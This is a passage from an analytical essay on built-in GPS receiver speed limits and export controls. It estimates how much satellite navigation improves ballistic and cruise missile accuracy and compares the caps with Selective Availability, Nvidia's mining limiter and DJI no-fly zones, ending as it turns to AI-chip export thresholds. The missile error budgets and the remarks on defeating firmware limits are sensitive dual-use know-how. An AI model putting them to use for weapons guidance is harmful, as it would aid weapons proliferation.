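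The explanation with the best evidence is that makers want to avoid licensing work. Society of Robots guesses that arms export rules would make an uncapped receiver "a huge pain" to sell abroad. According to the Office of Space Commerce, an American exporter first checks whether the product is on the Munitions List, then whether it is on the Commerce Department's list, and then whether an exception for friendly countries applies. The answers determine whether the exporter needs an arms licence, an ordinary licence or none. A cut-off lets a maker give the easiest answers to these questions for every unit it sells.

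Makers have also asked for assurances from customers who wanted the limit lifted. NASA's engineers had to promise in writing not to export their receivers, and Copenhagen Suborbitals had to convince its supplier that it was peaceful. Makers would have no reason to ask for such assurances if they kept the limit only because few people needed more.

Trimble's switch to exactly 600 m/s also suggests that it set the limit with export rules in mind. But surveyors use its SPS receivers on the ground, where the 600 m/s test doesn't apply, so the company may get no benefit from the limit in these products.

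## Did the limit keep satellite navigation out of weapons?

The limit did not keep satellite navigation out of cruise missiles or drones, because nearly all of them fly at less than half the speed at which it applies. It may have made satellite navigation harder to use in ballistic missiles, but the public evidence doesn't show how much harder. A working receiver would have made only a modest difference to the most common ballistic missiles of the 1990s.

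### How a ballistic missile navigates without satellites

Armies fired ballistic missiles at distant cities decades before GPS existed. The usual method is inertial navigation, which has been a key part of missile design since the 1950s, according to Bezick, Pue and Patzelt, in *Inertial Navigation for Guided Missile Systems*. It needs no outside signal. Gyroscopes keep track of which way the missile is pointing, accelerometers measure its acceleration $a$, and a computer adds up the acceleration to get velocity and the velocity to get position:

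$$v(t) = v_0 + \int_0^t a\,dt', \qquad x(t) = x_0 + \int_0^t v\,dt'$$

The computer also adds up the accelerometer's errors. If an accelerometer always reads too high by a small amount $b$, then after $t$ seconds the velocity is wrong by $bt$ and the position by $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$, so the position error grows with the square of the time.

The limit affects a simple ballistic missile less than one might expect, because the missile needs to navigate only for the minute or so that its engine runs.

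Each of a satellite receiver's measurements is a little noisy, but the error doesn't build up, so its fixes can correct an inertial system that has begun to drift. The defence analysts Gormley and McMahon pointed out in the mid-1990s that in a ballistic missile these corrections are useful only until the main engine stops. This early part of the flight is also when the missile crosses the limit's speed and altitude thresholds.

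### How much accuracy GPS would have added

In their 1995 RAND study, Pace and colleagues estimated that GPS would improve the Scud missile's accuracy by about 20 percent. Some people had expected GPS to do much more for cheap missiles, and the study cites a 1993 article by Raffi Gregorian for the suggestion that it could make Scuds ten times as accurate.

The estimate comes from work by two of the study's contributors, Gerald Frost and Irving Lachow. Their RAND paper, *GPS-Aided Guidance for Ballistic Missile Applications*, assessed American control policies for missiles with ranges of 300 to 1,000 km. The RAND study then added a hypothetical, more advanced short-range missile.

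Analysts usually measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle around the target in which half the shots would land. If the shots scatter evenly around the target, and $C$ is that radius, the chance of landing within a distance $r$ is

$$P(r) = 1 - 2^{-(r/C)^2}$$

The table gives the RAND estimates for $C$ and the chance of landing within 100 metres, calculated from the formula. The figures with GPS are for the civilian signal in 1995, when the United States was still degrading it.

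| Missile | Range | $C$ without GPS | $C$ with GPS | Within 100 m without GPS | Within 100 m with GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scud B | 300 km | 730 m | about 580 m | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| No Dong 1 | 1,000 km | 1,850 m | about 1,400 m | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Advanced short-range missile | 600 km | 600 m | 215 m | 1.9% | 14% |

Even with GPS, about 98 of every 100 Scuds would miss by more than 100 metres. The reason is that most of a Scud's error along its line of flight doesn't come from navigation. Pace and colleagues put the total at about 640 metres. They attributed 400 metres to imprecise engine shutdown and 440 metres to re-entry, where the wind and the air's density push the missile off course. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and

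$$\sqrt{400^2 + 440^2} \approx 595\ \text{m}$$

So if GPS had removed every other source of error, the miss along the line of flight would have shrunk only from about 640 to about 595 metres. The sideways error would have shrunk more, which accounts for most of the 20 percent.

This estimate was also generous to GPS, since it assumed that the receiver corrected every error that had built up while the engine was running. A real receiver on a shaking, accelerating rocket would have done worse. (NASA's cheap test receiver lost every satellite at lift-off, though its rocket accelerated much harder than a Scud.)

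By contrast, GPS cut the advanced missile's miss distance by almost two-thirds. This missile had much smaller errors at engine shutdown and re-entry, so navigation errors made up a larger share of the total. With the full civilian signal that became available in 2000, the estimated miss distance falls further, to about 160 metres.

GPS also offered larger gains in accuracy at very long range. According to Pace and colleagues, a missile with a range of 10,000 km and accelerometers that only just met the MTCR's control threshold would have a velocity error of about 1 m/s when its engine stopped, which would make it miss by about 1,900 metres. With the degraded civilian signal, this part of the miss would be about a third as large. In *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems*, Arthur and Kemp (2025) simulated whole trajectories to separate the sources of error, and discussed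 how far satellite navigation could improve intercontinental missiles.

These results weaken the case for the limit, because it least restricted the builders of crude missiles, who were the most likely to depend on an off-the-shelf receiver. It was far more restrictive for anyone who could build the advanced missile or an intercontinental one, but they could probably also have made their own receiver or removed a few lines of firmware from someone else's. The United States, Russia and China, which all have intercontinental missiles, also run their own satellite navigation systems.

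The value of accuracy also depends on the warhead. It is lowest for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which are the MTCR's main concern. Discussing cruise missiles, Pace and colleagues noted that a nuclear weapon could miss by hundreds of metres and still be effective against most targets. A Scud with an ordinary explosive warhead gains more from an extra 150 metres of accuracy.

### What a capped receiver would still have supplied

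The limit does not apply on the ground, and no speed limit could have stopped a launch crew from finding its own position with a handheld receiver. This was a real benefit for mobile launchers, because an inertial system can only measure movement from a starting point, so an error in the launcher's position carries through to the target. Pace and colleagues list better knowledge of the launch position among the main military benefits of GPS, for artillery and rocket launchers as well as for mobile missiles.

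A capped receiver would also have worked for the first 20 to 45 seconds of a 300 km missile's one-minute burn, depending on how the receiver's maker applied the limit. After that, the missile would have had only its inertial system, whose errors would have started to build up again.

So the limit would have made an ordinary receiver less useful to a missile builder, but not useless. An unlimited receiver would have improved a Scud by only about 20 percent, so the limit could have denied its builder at most that improvement, and probably somewhat less.

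### Ballistic missiles since the 1990s

According to Gormley and McMahon, there was evidence by 1995 that Pakistan, China, Burma, Israel, Iran, Russia, France and Germany had looked into putting GPS into missiles or unmanned aircraft. Gormley and McMahon expected ballistic missiles in the developing world to be accurate to no better than 200 to 300 metres for the foreseeable future, even with satellite corrections.

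India had nearly reached that level already without relying on satellites. Gormley and McMahon put the accuracy of its Prithvi missile at about 250 metres, using an inertial system and guidance commands from outside the missile. China was developing the M-9, with a reported accuracy of 300 metres. Iraq's Al Hussein, a lengthened Scud, had an accuracy of about 2 km in the 1991 Gulf War. These missiles differed in accuracy by much more than GPS would have improved a Scud's, so the quality of the rest of the missile evidently mattered more.

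The forecast no longer held by January 2020, when Iranian ballistic missiles hit individual buildings at Al Asad air base in Iraq, which a missile with an accuracy of 200 metres would rarely do. The damage doesn't show whether the missiles used satellite navigation, better inertial systems, steering during the descent or some combination. If they used satellite navigation, the limit had failed to stop Iran by then, but it could still have delayed the Iranian programme earlier.

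Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, examined the remains of a North Korean ballistic missile that struck Kharkiv in January 2024 and counted more than 290 foreign electronic components. This shows that export controls in general did not keep Western-branded electronics out of North Korean missiles. But the count doesn't establish whether the missile had a satellite receiver, whether any receiver was a civilian model, or whether its firmware had a speed limit.

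### Cruise missiles and drones fly too slowly

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead, and most use small jet engines that keep them below 900 km/h (250 m/s). That is less than half of either the old threshold of 515 m/s or the current one of 600 m/s. Reconnaissance drones of the 1990s typically flew at 360 to 540 km/h (100 to 150 m/s). Even a perfect, tamper-proof limit would not stop a receiver from working throughout the flight of these missiles and drones.

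Satellite navigation is also far more useful to these weapons than to a Scud. At 250 m/s, a 300 km flight takes 20 minutes, and the missile has to navigate the whole way. The position error from an accelerometer grows with the square of the time, so it is several hundred times larger after 20 minutes than after one minute, which is about how long a ballistic missile's engine burns.

Pace and colleagues compared GPS with inertial systems of different quality. One system was close to the best that a developing country could legally buy, and its error exceeded that of the degraded civilian GPS signal within about two minutes. A system ten times better, which needed an export licence, took about ten minutes to reach that point. Neither was accurate enough alone for a long flight, but a cheap GPS receiver could correct both all the way to the target.

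The receiver was the cheapest part of such a system. Gormley and McMahon report that stand-alone inertial systems for Western airliners cost roughly $150,000 in the mid-1990s, and less accurate ones about $50,000. Rockwell, an American electronics company, was selling a GPS receiver of about 10 by 6 cm for $450, or $250 in bulk.

Seven years later, Christopher Bolkcom of the Congressional Research Service told a Senate subcommittee that GPS had probably done more than any other development to draw attention to the spread of cruise missiles (*Statement of Christopher Bolkcom*, 2002). He said nearly all the technology in them had legitimate civilian uses, which made its spread difficult to monitor or control. An industry study, NDIA's *Feasibility of Third World Advanced Ballistic and Cruise Missile Threat* (1999), listed commercial GPS instruments first among the tools a developing country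 could use to build new cruise missiles or upgrade old ones. It concluded that international agreements had failed to curtail their spread. The NDIA is a trade association for defence companies, which stood to gain from new missile defences, so its warning deserves some caution, but its point about GPS agrees with the other two sources.

A few cruise missiles are supersonic and exceed the speed threshold. The old rule let a receiver work in one that flew low, though the current test covers receivers designed for airborne use. But a supersonic cruise missile normally needs a ramjet, an engine that uses the missile's own speed to compress the incoming air, and Bolkcom said in 2002 that most countries of concern could get ramjets only by buying them. The limit was therefore relevant mainly to the cruise missiles that these countries were least able to build.

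The MTCR has a separate test for receivers designed for large cruise missiles, but it doesn't close this gap because a builder can instead use an ordinary module bought from a distributor.

### What investigators found in Ukraine

Investigators who took apart weapons from the war in Ukraine found satellite navigation modules from u-blox in Russian Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones. The Swiss company's M8 receivers have a limit of 500 m/s. The Orlan-10 flies at no more than about 150 km/h (42 m/s), less than a tenth of that limit. Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone, which Russia has used in large numbers since 2022, combines inertial and satellite navigation and cruises at about 185 km/h (51 m/s).

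Nobody had to modify the u-blox modules, because the drones never flew fast enough to trigger the speed limit, so the limit did not fail in the usual sense. But these finds contradict the assumption, if anyone still held it, that a limit aimed at ballistic missiles would keep civilian receivers out of weapons generally.

Reports on recovered electronics also have a weakness as evidence about the limit. Investigators read the chip markings, which identify the maker and sometimes the production batch, but investigators, like customs officers, can't tell from the markings whether a receiver has the limit. They would have to test an intact receiver with simulated signals, and few electronics survive a ballistic missile's impact in that condition.

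Jamming has done more to hinder satellite-guided weapons in recent wars than any limit inside the receiver. GPS signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. Pace and colleagues cite tests in which a one-watt jammer could disable a commercial receiver 22 km away. According to the Belfer Center, GPS disruption has degraded two American weapons, the Excalibur artillery shell and a long-range version of the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. The same techniques also hurt civilians. In March 2026, Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for more than a thousand commercial ships in one day. Jamming works on both slow and fast weapons, but only near the jammer, and a missile with a good inertial system can often keep navigating without satellites.

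### Why missing evidence settles so little

Even if investigators examined ballistic missiles for years and never found an ordinary civilian receiver in one, that would not prove the limit worked, because there are at least two other explanations.

One explanation is that the builders had better sources of guidance. They could use inertial systems, send commands from the ground, buy receivers from a maker in their own country, where no export rule applied, or write the receiver's software themselves. The other is that they didn't need satellite navigation, because they had nuclear warheads, wanted to frighten a city rather than hit a particular building, or knew that GPS would improve a Scud by only about 20 percent.

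All of these lead us to expect the same thing, which is no civilian receivers in the wreckage. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the difficulty precise. If $N$ stands for finding none, $W$ for the limit having worked and $I$ for its having been irrelevant, then

$$\frac{P(W \mid N)}{P(I \mid N)} = \frac{P(N \mid W)}{P(N \mid I)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(I)}$$

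The evidence affects the result only through the first fraction on the right. As a made-up example, suppose the chance of finding none is 95 percent if the limit worked and 90 percent if it was irrelevant. The fraction is then about 1.06, so even after years of searching, somebody who started out 50 percent confident that the limit worked should be only 51 percent confident.

Official records don't help much, because for a long time officials hardly looked. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, examined American exports of technology for cruise missiles and drones. The Arms Control Association summarised what it found about checks after the goods had left the country, for the fiscal years 1998 to 2002:

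| Department | Exports | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| State | 786 licences for cruise missile and drone technology | 4 |
| Defense | more than 500 cruise missiles | none |
| Commerce | nearly 2,500 missile-related licences | about 1 percent |

Officials agreed that there should be more checks. They also defended their record by noting that the auditors had reported no evidence that American exports had helped missiles to spread, but so few checks were unlikely to find any. The government had paperwork for these exports because they were licensed. An ordinary capped receiver usually needs no individual licence, so there may be no official record of who bought it.

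The evidence is better for export controls as a whole. Gormley and McMahon credit the MTCR with helping to derail some ballistic missile programmes. By 1995, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Iraq had apparently ended theirs, and North Korea was the main remaining supplier of the missiles that the MTCR restricts. But the MTCR covered engines, fuels, materials and complete missiles as well as navigation, and governments also used diplomacy and, in Iraq's case, war. One line about GPS receivers can't account for much of the effect, and there is no obvious way to work out how much.

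Other kinds of evidence could settle more. If a missile programme's purchasing records showed that its engineers had tried to buy an uncapped receiver, failed, and lost a year building their own, that would be strong evidence that the limit worked. A working receiver from a recovered missile, with its limit removed, would be strong evidence that this builder had got past it. Manufacturers could also publish how many suspicious requests for uncapped receivers they have refused, but they have little reason to do so, and the buyers have no reason to disclose their requests.

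### The case for cost and delay

Defenders generally don't claim that export controls can stop a determined government. Gormley and McMahon write that even a perfectly crafted strategy could only slow the spread of cruise missiles, but they argue that slowing it is worthwhile because it raises the buyer's costs and risks and gives other countries time to develop defences. By that standard, a limit on GPS receivers could be a success even if every missile builder eventually got around it.

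The argument from cost is weak for GPS receivers. A Scud B sold for about $1 million in 1991, according to Bolkcom. If the limit had forced its builder to replace a $450 receiver with one that cost a hundred times as much, the missile's price would have risen by less than 5 percent, which would not have deterred any government that could afford a missile force.

A better argument for the limit is that it made getting a suitable receiver riskier. A missile builder who could otherwise have bought one anonymously from any shop had to ask a manufacturer to remove the limit, find a specialist supplier or assign engineers to the problem. The first two options meant dealing with someone who could refuse. The volunteers of Copenhagen Suborbitals, for example, had to convince their supplier that their rocket was peaceful. A front company for a missile programme would probably have found this harder,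 and the attempt might have exposed it.

The wider rules strengthen this effect. Under the MTCR guidelines, members must require permission even for unlisted goods if officials have warned the exporter that the goods may be for a missile meant to carry weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who knows this without a warning must report it. So a suspicious request can lead to a refusal even when the receiver has a limit and would normally need no licence. But this works only if somebody notices the request, and a buyer of ordinary modules for slow drones has no reason to make an unusual one.

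Delay is the hardest effect to judge. In the early 1990s, writing software for a GPS receiver was specialist work, and the limit might have delayed a small programme by months or years. Any delay must have shrunk as software-defined receivers and foreign suppliers became more common. No public estimate of its length exists for either period.

These benefits are uncertain, but the limit caused little trouble for anyone except amateur rocket builders and university satellite teams. Many people would consider that trouble justified if the limit delayed even one missile programme by a few months.

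However, a government that wanted precise strikes had a cheaper option in cruise missiles. Gormley and McMahon cite a US Army estimate that $50 million would buy at least 100 cruise missiles, or 15 ballistic missiles and three launchers. The cruise missiles would also be more accurate, because they could use satellite fixes all the way to the target. Bolkcom argued that there are so many ways to acquire cruise missiles that a buyer who fails with one method can try another. Price and accuracy were reason enough to choose cruise missiles, and there is no sign that the limit pushed anybody to switch to them from ballistic missiles. But the limit applied only to ballistic missiles, which were more expensive and benefited less from GPS.

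## How have other built-in limits fared?

Three other well-known limits lasted about two to ten years before the organisations that imposed them removed them. The US government ended Selective Availability, which had made civilian GPS less accurate. The chip company Nvidia dropped a limiter that slowed its graphics cards when they mined a cryptocurrency, but miners had already found ways around it. The Chinese drone maker DJI stopped blocking flights into restricted areas in Europe and the United States.

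Each of these limits differs importantly from the GPS cap. Selective Availability degraded the signal itself, so it affected every civilian user. Nvidia's customers could earn money by defeating the limiter. DJI's limit depended on a map that the company had to keep up to date, and keeping the limit did not make it easier for DJI to get an export licence.

### Selective Availability

The designers of GPS expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military one to about 10. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System: A Shared National Asset* (1995), tests of the early satellites showed a much smaller difference. In the late 1970s, a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon chose 500 metres, changed it to 100 in 1983, and switched on the limit, called Selective Availability,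 on 25 March 1990.

The satellites varied the timing of their clocks, and they could also broadcast slightly wrong orbit data. A clock error of a ten-millionth of a second makes the measured distance wrong by 30 metres. Military receivers used keys to remove both errors.

The Council estimated how much of the civilian error this caused. Selective Availability added a typical error of 24 metres to each measured distance, and everything else, mainly the atmosphere, added 8.1 metres. With typical satellite positions, the horizontal error is about twice the distance error. Doubling it again gives the radius of a circle that contains about 95 percent of fixes:

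$$2 \times 2 \times \sqrt{24^2 + 8.1^2} \approx 101\ \text{m}, \qquad 2 \times 2 \times 8.1 \approx 32\ \text{m}$$

*Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, an official US web page, compares fixes from a reference station in Erlanger, Kentucky, on the days before and after Selective Availability ended. On 1 May 2000, 95 percent of the station's fixes fell within 45 metres of its true position, and on 3 May they fell within 6.3 metres. The station had a better receiver than most people had, one that could correct for the upper atmosphere. Officials promised ordinary users an improvement from 100 metres to between 10 and 20.

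#### How correction services undermined it

Surveyors and ships' pilots needed accuracy better than 100 metres long before 2000, and they could buy it from differential GPS services. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995) put the resulting accuracy at 5 to 10 metres or less. The National Research Council found commercial services with accuracy approaching 1 metre in most populated parts of the world.

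The Pentagon could make the error larger, but a correction station would simply measure the larger error and broadcast that. What mattered more was how quickly the error changed. The Council calculated how often a station would have to send corrections to keep this part of the error under 0.2 metres. Selective Availability made the measured distance drift with a typical acceleration of 0.004 m/s², so the time $t$ before a correction went stale was given by

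$$0.2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.004 \times t^2, \qquad t = 10\ \text{seconds}$$

Selective Availability made correction services send data more often, which cost money, but it could not stop them from working. Without it, the satellites' clocks were so steady that a correction would last about 22 minutes.

Some of these services belonged to the US government. While the Air Force was degrading the signal, the Coast Guard was building a correction network for ships and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning one for aircraft. These networks also warned users of faulty satellites, so they were useful even without Selective Availability. But the Coast Guard's network closed in 2020, and *Augmentation Systems*, another official page, lists the permanent end of Selective Availability among the reasons.

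The Pentagon argued that an enemy was more likely to use the uncorrected civilian signal, because corrections took extra skill and effort, and that its forces could jam or destroy the correction stations. The Council replied that anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could also set up a station. A small one took less than an hour to install and was hard to detect. Russia's GLONASS also offered an undegraded signal. The Council recommended switching Selective Availability off immediately and instead jamming all satellite navigation in a war zone.

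The Council's argument is convincing for a capable enemy but less so for a poorly organised one, which might well have relied on whatever accuracy an ordinary receiver gave it. However, the Council pointed out that accuracy to 100 metres was already enough to terrorise a city, so the limit did little to prevent that kind of attack either.

#### Who wanted it gone, and why it ended

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1996 that the armed services wanted to keep Selective Availability, while civil aviation groups and others wanted to end it. Receiver makers also stood to gain from ending it. The National Research Council cited a forecast that the North American market would reach $64 billion by 2004 without Selective Availability and $42 billion with it. Those totals look high, since the industry's own council expected sales of about $8.5 billion in 2000, but nobody seems to have doubted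 that the market would be larger without it.

The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) promised that the government would stop degrading GPS signals within a decade and required a yearly review from 2000. The practice ended at the first review. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) gave three reasons: civilian users would benefit, threat assessments found minimal impact on national security, and the military had shown that it could deny GPS in one region without affecting the rest of the world.

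Officials treated the ability to deny GPS within a region as the deciding factor. At the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), Assistant Secretary of Defense Arthur Money said that the government would not have acted until it could counter an enemy's use of GPS. The last convincing test was that February.

The government also had an unannounced reason. A secret memo to the president, since released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), said that the decision might influence Europeans who were considering their own system, Galileo, which they later built. It added, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." At the briefing, the head of the US weather and ocean agency said that foreign systems were "not really a driver". Both statements could be true, because the memo lists military and economic reasons first.

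The change took a minute or two. The Air Force sent a command to the satellites, and every civilian receiver became more accurate without modification. Nobody could remove the GPS speed limit that way, because it is built into millions of separate devices.

But a government that can lift a limit by command can also restore it. Clinton ordered the Pentagon to do nothing that would prevent reactivation. In 2007, a NASA specialist told an advisory board that many countries still distrusted GPS for this reason, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007). That September, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) announced that the next generation of satellites, GPS III, would not have the feature.

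### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia's limiter restricted one kind of computation on a general-purpose chip, which makes it the closest of the three to proposals for limits on AI chips. Nvidia aimed it at people who mined Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency. Miners' computers made vast numbers of guesses at a puzzle, and the network paid miners roughly in proportion to their hash rate, the number of guesses per second. Graphics cards could make these guesses quickly, so miners bought them in bulk and gamers struggled to find any.

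Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 card on 25 February 2021. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* said that the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve the hash rate, while games would run at full speed.

Nvidia said it wanted its GeForce cards to reach gamers. It also had a commercial interest, because the hash rate limiter gave miners a reason to buy the separate mining cards it was launching, which had no video outputs. Mining-specific sales brought in $150 million in the first quarter of 2021, according to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021).

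#### What a miner could gain

Suppose a card earns $R$ a day at full speed and uses electricity worth $E$. The miner's daily profit is $R - E$ without the limiter and $\tfrac{1}{2}R - E$ with it. If electricity costs a fifth of the full income, the profit falls from $0.8R$ to $0.3R$. Defeating the limiter would then multiply the profit by about 2.7, every day, on every card. (This assumes that a limited card uses as much electricity as an unlimited one. If it uses less, the gain is smaller.)

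A driver would gain nothing by removing the speed limit from a car's GPS receiver. But a cryptocurrency miner with a thousand graphics cards could afford to pay a programmer to remove the cards' mining limit, and a programmer who succeeded could sell the result to thousands of other miners.

#### How the limit gave way

AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned before the card went on sale that if Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining was only in the driver, miners would need to defeat just one driver version and could then use it on every card. Nvidia's spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo replied that the limit wasn't only in the driver. TechPowerUp quotes him as saying that "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented the limit from being removed.

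Nvidia caused the first failure within three weeks. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that the company had published a test driver containing code meant for internal development, which removed the limiter "in some configurations". The handshake may have worked exactly as Del Rizzo said, but it could not protect against an unlimited driver from Nvidia itself.

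Nvidia could repair the limit on Ethereum mining only on new cards. Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would not work with the older drivers. Nvidia then added the limiter to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Earlier copies of these models had no limit, so Nvidia had the new ones labelled "Lite Hash Rate". This let buyers see the restriction on the box, whereas many GPS makers are less open about their limits.

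Mining programmers did the rest over the following year.

| Date | What happened | Ethereum speed on limited cards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia released the RTX 3060 | about 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia's own test driver removed the limiter | up to 100% in some configurations |
| May 2021 | Nvidia shipped cards with a stronger limiter | about 50% on the new cards |
| August 2021 | miners' software recovered part of the lost speed | about 70% |
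| May 2022 | miners' software recovered nearly all of it | about 100% on most models |
| October 2022 | Nvidia released a driver without the limiter | 100% |

The stronger version therefore worked fully for about three months and partly for about a year. By October 2022 it had no purpose, because Ethereum had switched that September to a method of securing its network that needs no mining, and demand from miners had collapsed.

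Even when Nvidia's Ethereum limiter was at its strongest, miners had other options. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* shows that the top card, the RTX 3090, never received the limiter. Miners could also buy older copies of the other cards second-hand, buy Nvidia's mining cards, or mine a different currency.

It is hard to say whether gamers got more cards as a result. Cards remained scarce and expensive through 2021, but they might have been scarcer without the limiter. Losing even 30 percent of a card's income for nine months gave miners some reason to buy fewer cards. If Nvidia only wanted to get through a temporary shortage, a limit that lasted a year could have been worthwhile.

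### DJI's no-fly zones

A drone with a GPS receiver can determine its position, so its maker can program it to stay out of certain places. DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, did this with a system called geofencing. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its position with a map of restricted zones. If it was in or near one, the app warned the pilot and the drone would not enter.

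DJI had already introduced simpler zones around airports, but it expanded the system in 2015. That January, a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn, and EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes “Geo-Fencing” From DJI Drones In The U.S* dates the geofence to that accident. From December, a mandatory update gave drones in the United States and Europe a new map, with temporary zones for events such as stadium matches. By the time the hard block was removed in the United States, the places it covered included airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires.

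Airports and the police had an obvious interest in the block, and so did DJI, because each dangerous flight by a customer made strict regulation more likely. The block probably hindered professionals with permission to fly the most, such as a surveyor hired by an airport. They had to ask DJI to unlock the zone because the drone had no way to verify their permission. Some pilots removed the block instead, and by 2017 at least one company was selling modifications to do this. Most owners had little reason to remove it, since they could fly somewhere else.

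#### Why DJI dropped the block

DJI removed the hard block country by country. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, it began in January 2024 with countries including Britain, France and Germany. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed that June, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. In the United States, DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its apps would use official FAA data instead of the company's own map. Restricted zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot sees an alert and can fly on, though doing so may still be illegal.

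Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports DJI's argument that the operator should be responsible for a flight. The company also pointed to Remote ID, an FAA rule that requires drones to broadcast their identity and position. Remote ID helps the police find the pilot after a drone flies near an airport, but it doesn't keep the drone away. DJI was in effect replacing prevention with a better chance of punishment, which works on careless pilots but much less well on someone planning an attack.

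The timing made some people suspicious. Drones were interfering with aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires that same month, and Congress had threatened to ban DJI's products. Heise online raised the possibility that DJI no longer wanted to help protect American airspace after the government restricted its imports. But DJI had started removing the block in Europe a year earlier, so American politics can't be the whole explanation. The company also had a simpler motive, since removing the block meant it no longer had to maintain its own map of restricted airspace or decide which pilots deserved an exception.

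DJI does not appear to have restored the hard block in 2026. The main change since then came in December 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, added foreign-made drones to its list of security risks. New models can therefore no longer get approval. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* explains that officials worried about spying, especially by China, and puts DJI's market share at 70 percent. The ban does not keep drones that Americans already own out of restricted areas.

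### Comparing the four limits

| Limit | Where it was enforced | Users' incentive to defeat it | Substitutes | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS speed and altitude cap | receiver firmware | none for most, strong for rocket and satellite builders | uncapped receivers, software-defined receivers | about 1991 to the present |
| Selective Availability | satellite signal | moderate, for anyone who needed better than 100 m | correction services, GLONASS | March 1990 to May 2000 |
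| Nvidia's mining limiter | driver, firmware and chip | strong, because it halved miners' income | unlimited cards, mining cards, other currencies | February 2021 to October 2022, fully beaten on most models by May 2022 |
| DJI's no-fly zones | drone firmware and app | weak for most, occasional for professionals | other makers' drones, official unlocking | about 2015 to January 2025 in the United States |

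Incentives seem to best explain how long each limit lasted. The limit that cost its users the most money was the first to fall, and the one that most users never notice has lasted longest. Good substitutes were available in all four cases, so they can't explain the differences.

The upkeep a limit needs may also matter. DJI had to revise its map constantly, Nvidia had to defend its limiter in each new driver, and the Air Force had to justify Selective Availability in a yearly review. The GPS cap is two fixed numbers that a maker can copy from one product to the next, so it could survive for decades simply because nobody has a reason to reconsider it.

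Four cases are far too few to establish any of this. If incentives had no effect and the four lifetimes fell in random order, the limit with the strongest incentive would still have the shortest life a quarter of the time. One time in twelve, the limit with the weakest incentive would also have the longest life. Anyone who tries several explanations until one fits will find such a pattern more often.

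The cases also differ in many ways at once. Nvidia's limiter had the most motivated opponents, but it was also the newest, and the currency it targeted stopped using miners. A different selection of cases could easily suggest the opposite. Many colour photocopiers have blocked the copying of banknotes for decades, although a forger would profit from defeating the block. The region codes that tied DVDs to one part of the world failed quickly, even though most viewers had little to gain from getting around them.

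How long a limit stays in place is a poor measure of how well it works. Selective Availability stayed on for five years after the National Research Council found it largely ineffective, and Nvidia's limiter remained in its drivers for five months after miners had bypassed it on most cards.

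## What would a comparable limit on an AI chip be?

The closest existing equivalent to a GPS receiver's limits is an AI chip that its maker slowed down to stay below an export threshold, such as Nvidia's A800 or H800. Researchers have also proposed chips that slow down on command, stop when a licence expires, connect to only a limited number of other chips, count their own calculations or help officials check where they are. Most proposals to restrict what a chip can do are still designs or simulations. The main chip-security bill in the US Congress deals with chips' location rather than their speed.

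Governments are interested in chips because leading AI developers need so many of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says these developers typically use more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, advanced chips depend on very few companies: Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential machinery. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them need not affect phones or cars.

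People want different things from such a rule. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for hard caps on AI computation, enforced partly by security features in the chips. Others only want to know whether smugglers have taken a chip to China. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts the proposals into 20 mechanisms, including some that don't change the chip, such as inspections and cloud billing records.

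### Chips cut down to fit export rules

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Its new list entry, 3A090, had two tests, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both:

- a processing score of at least 4,800
- links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total.

The score is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

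$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992$$

It has twelve links of 50 GB/s each, which add up to exactly 600.

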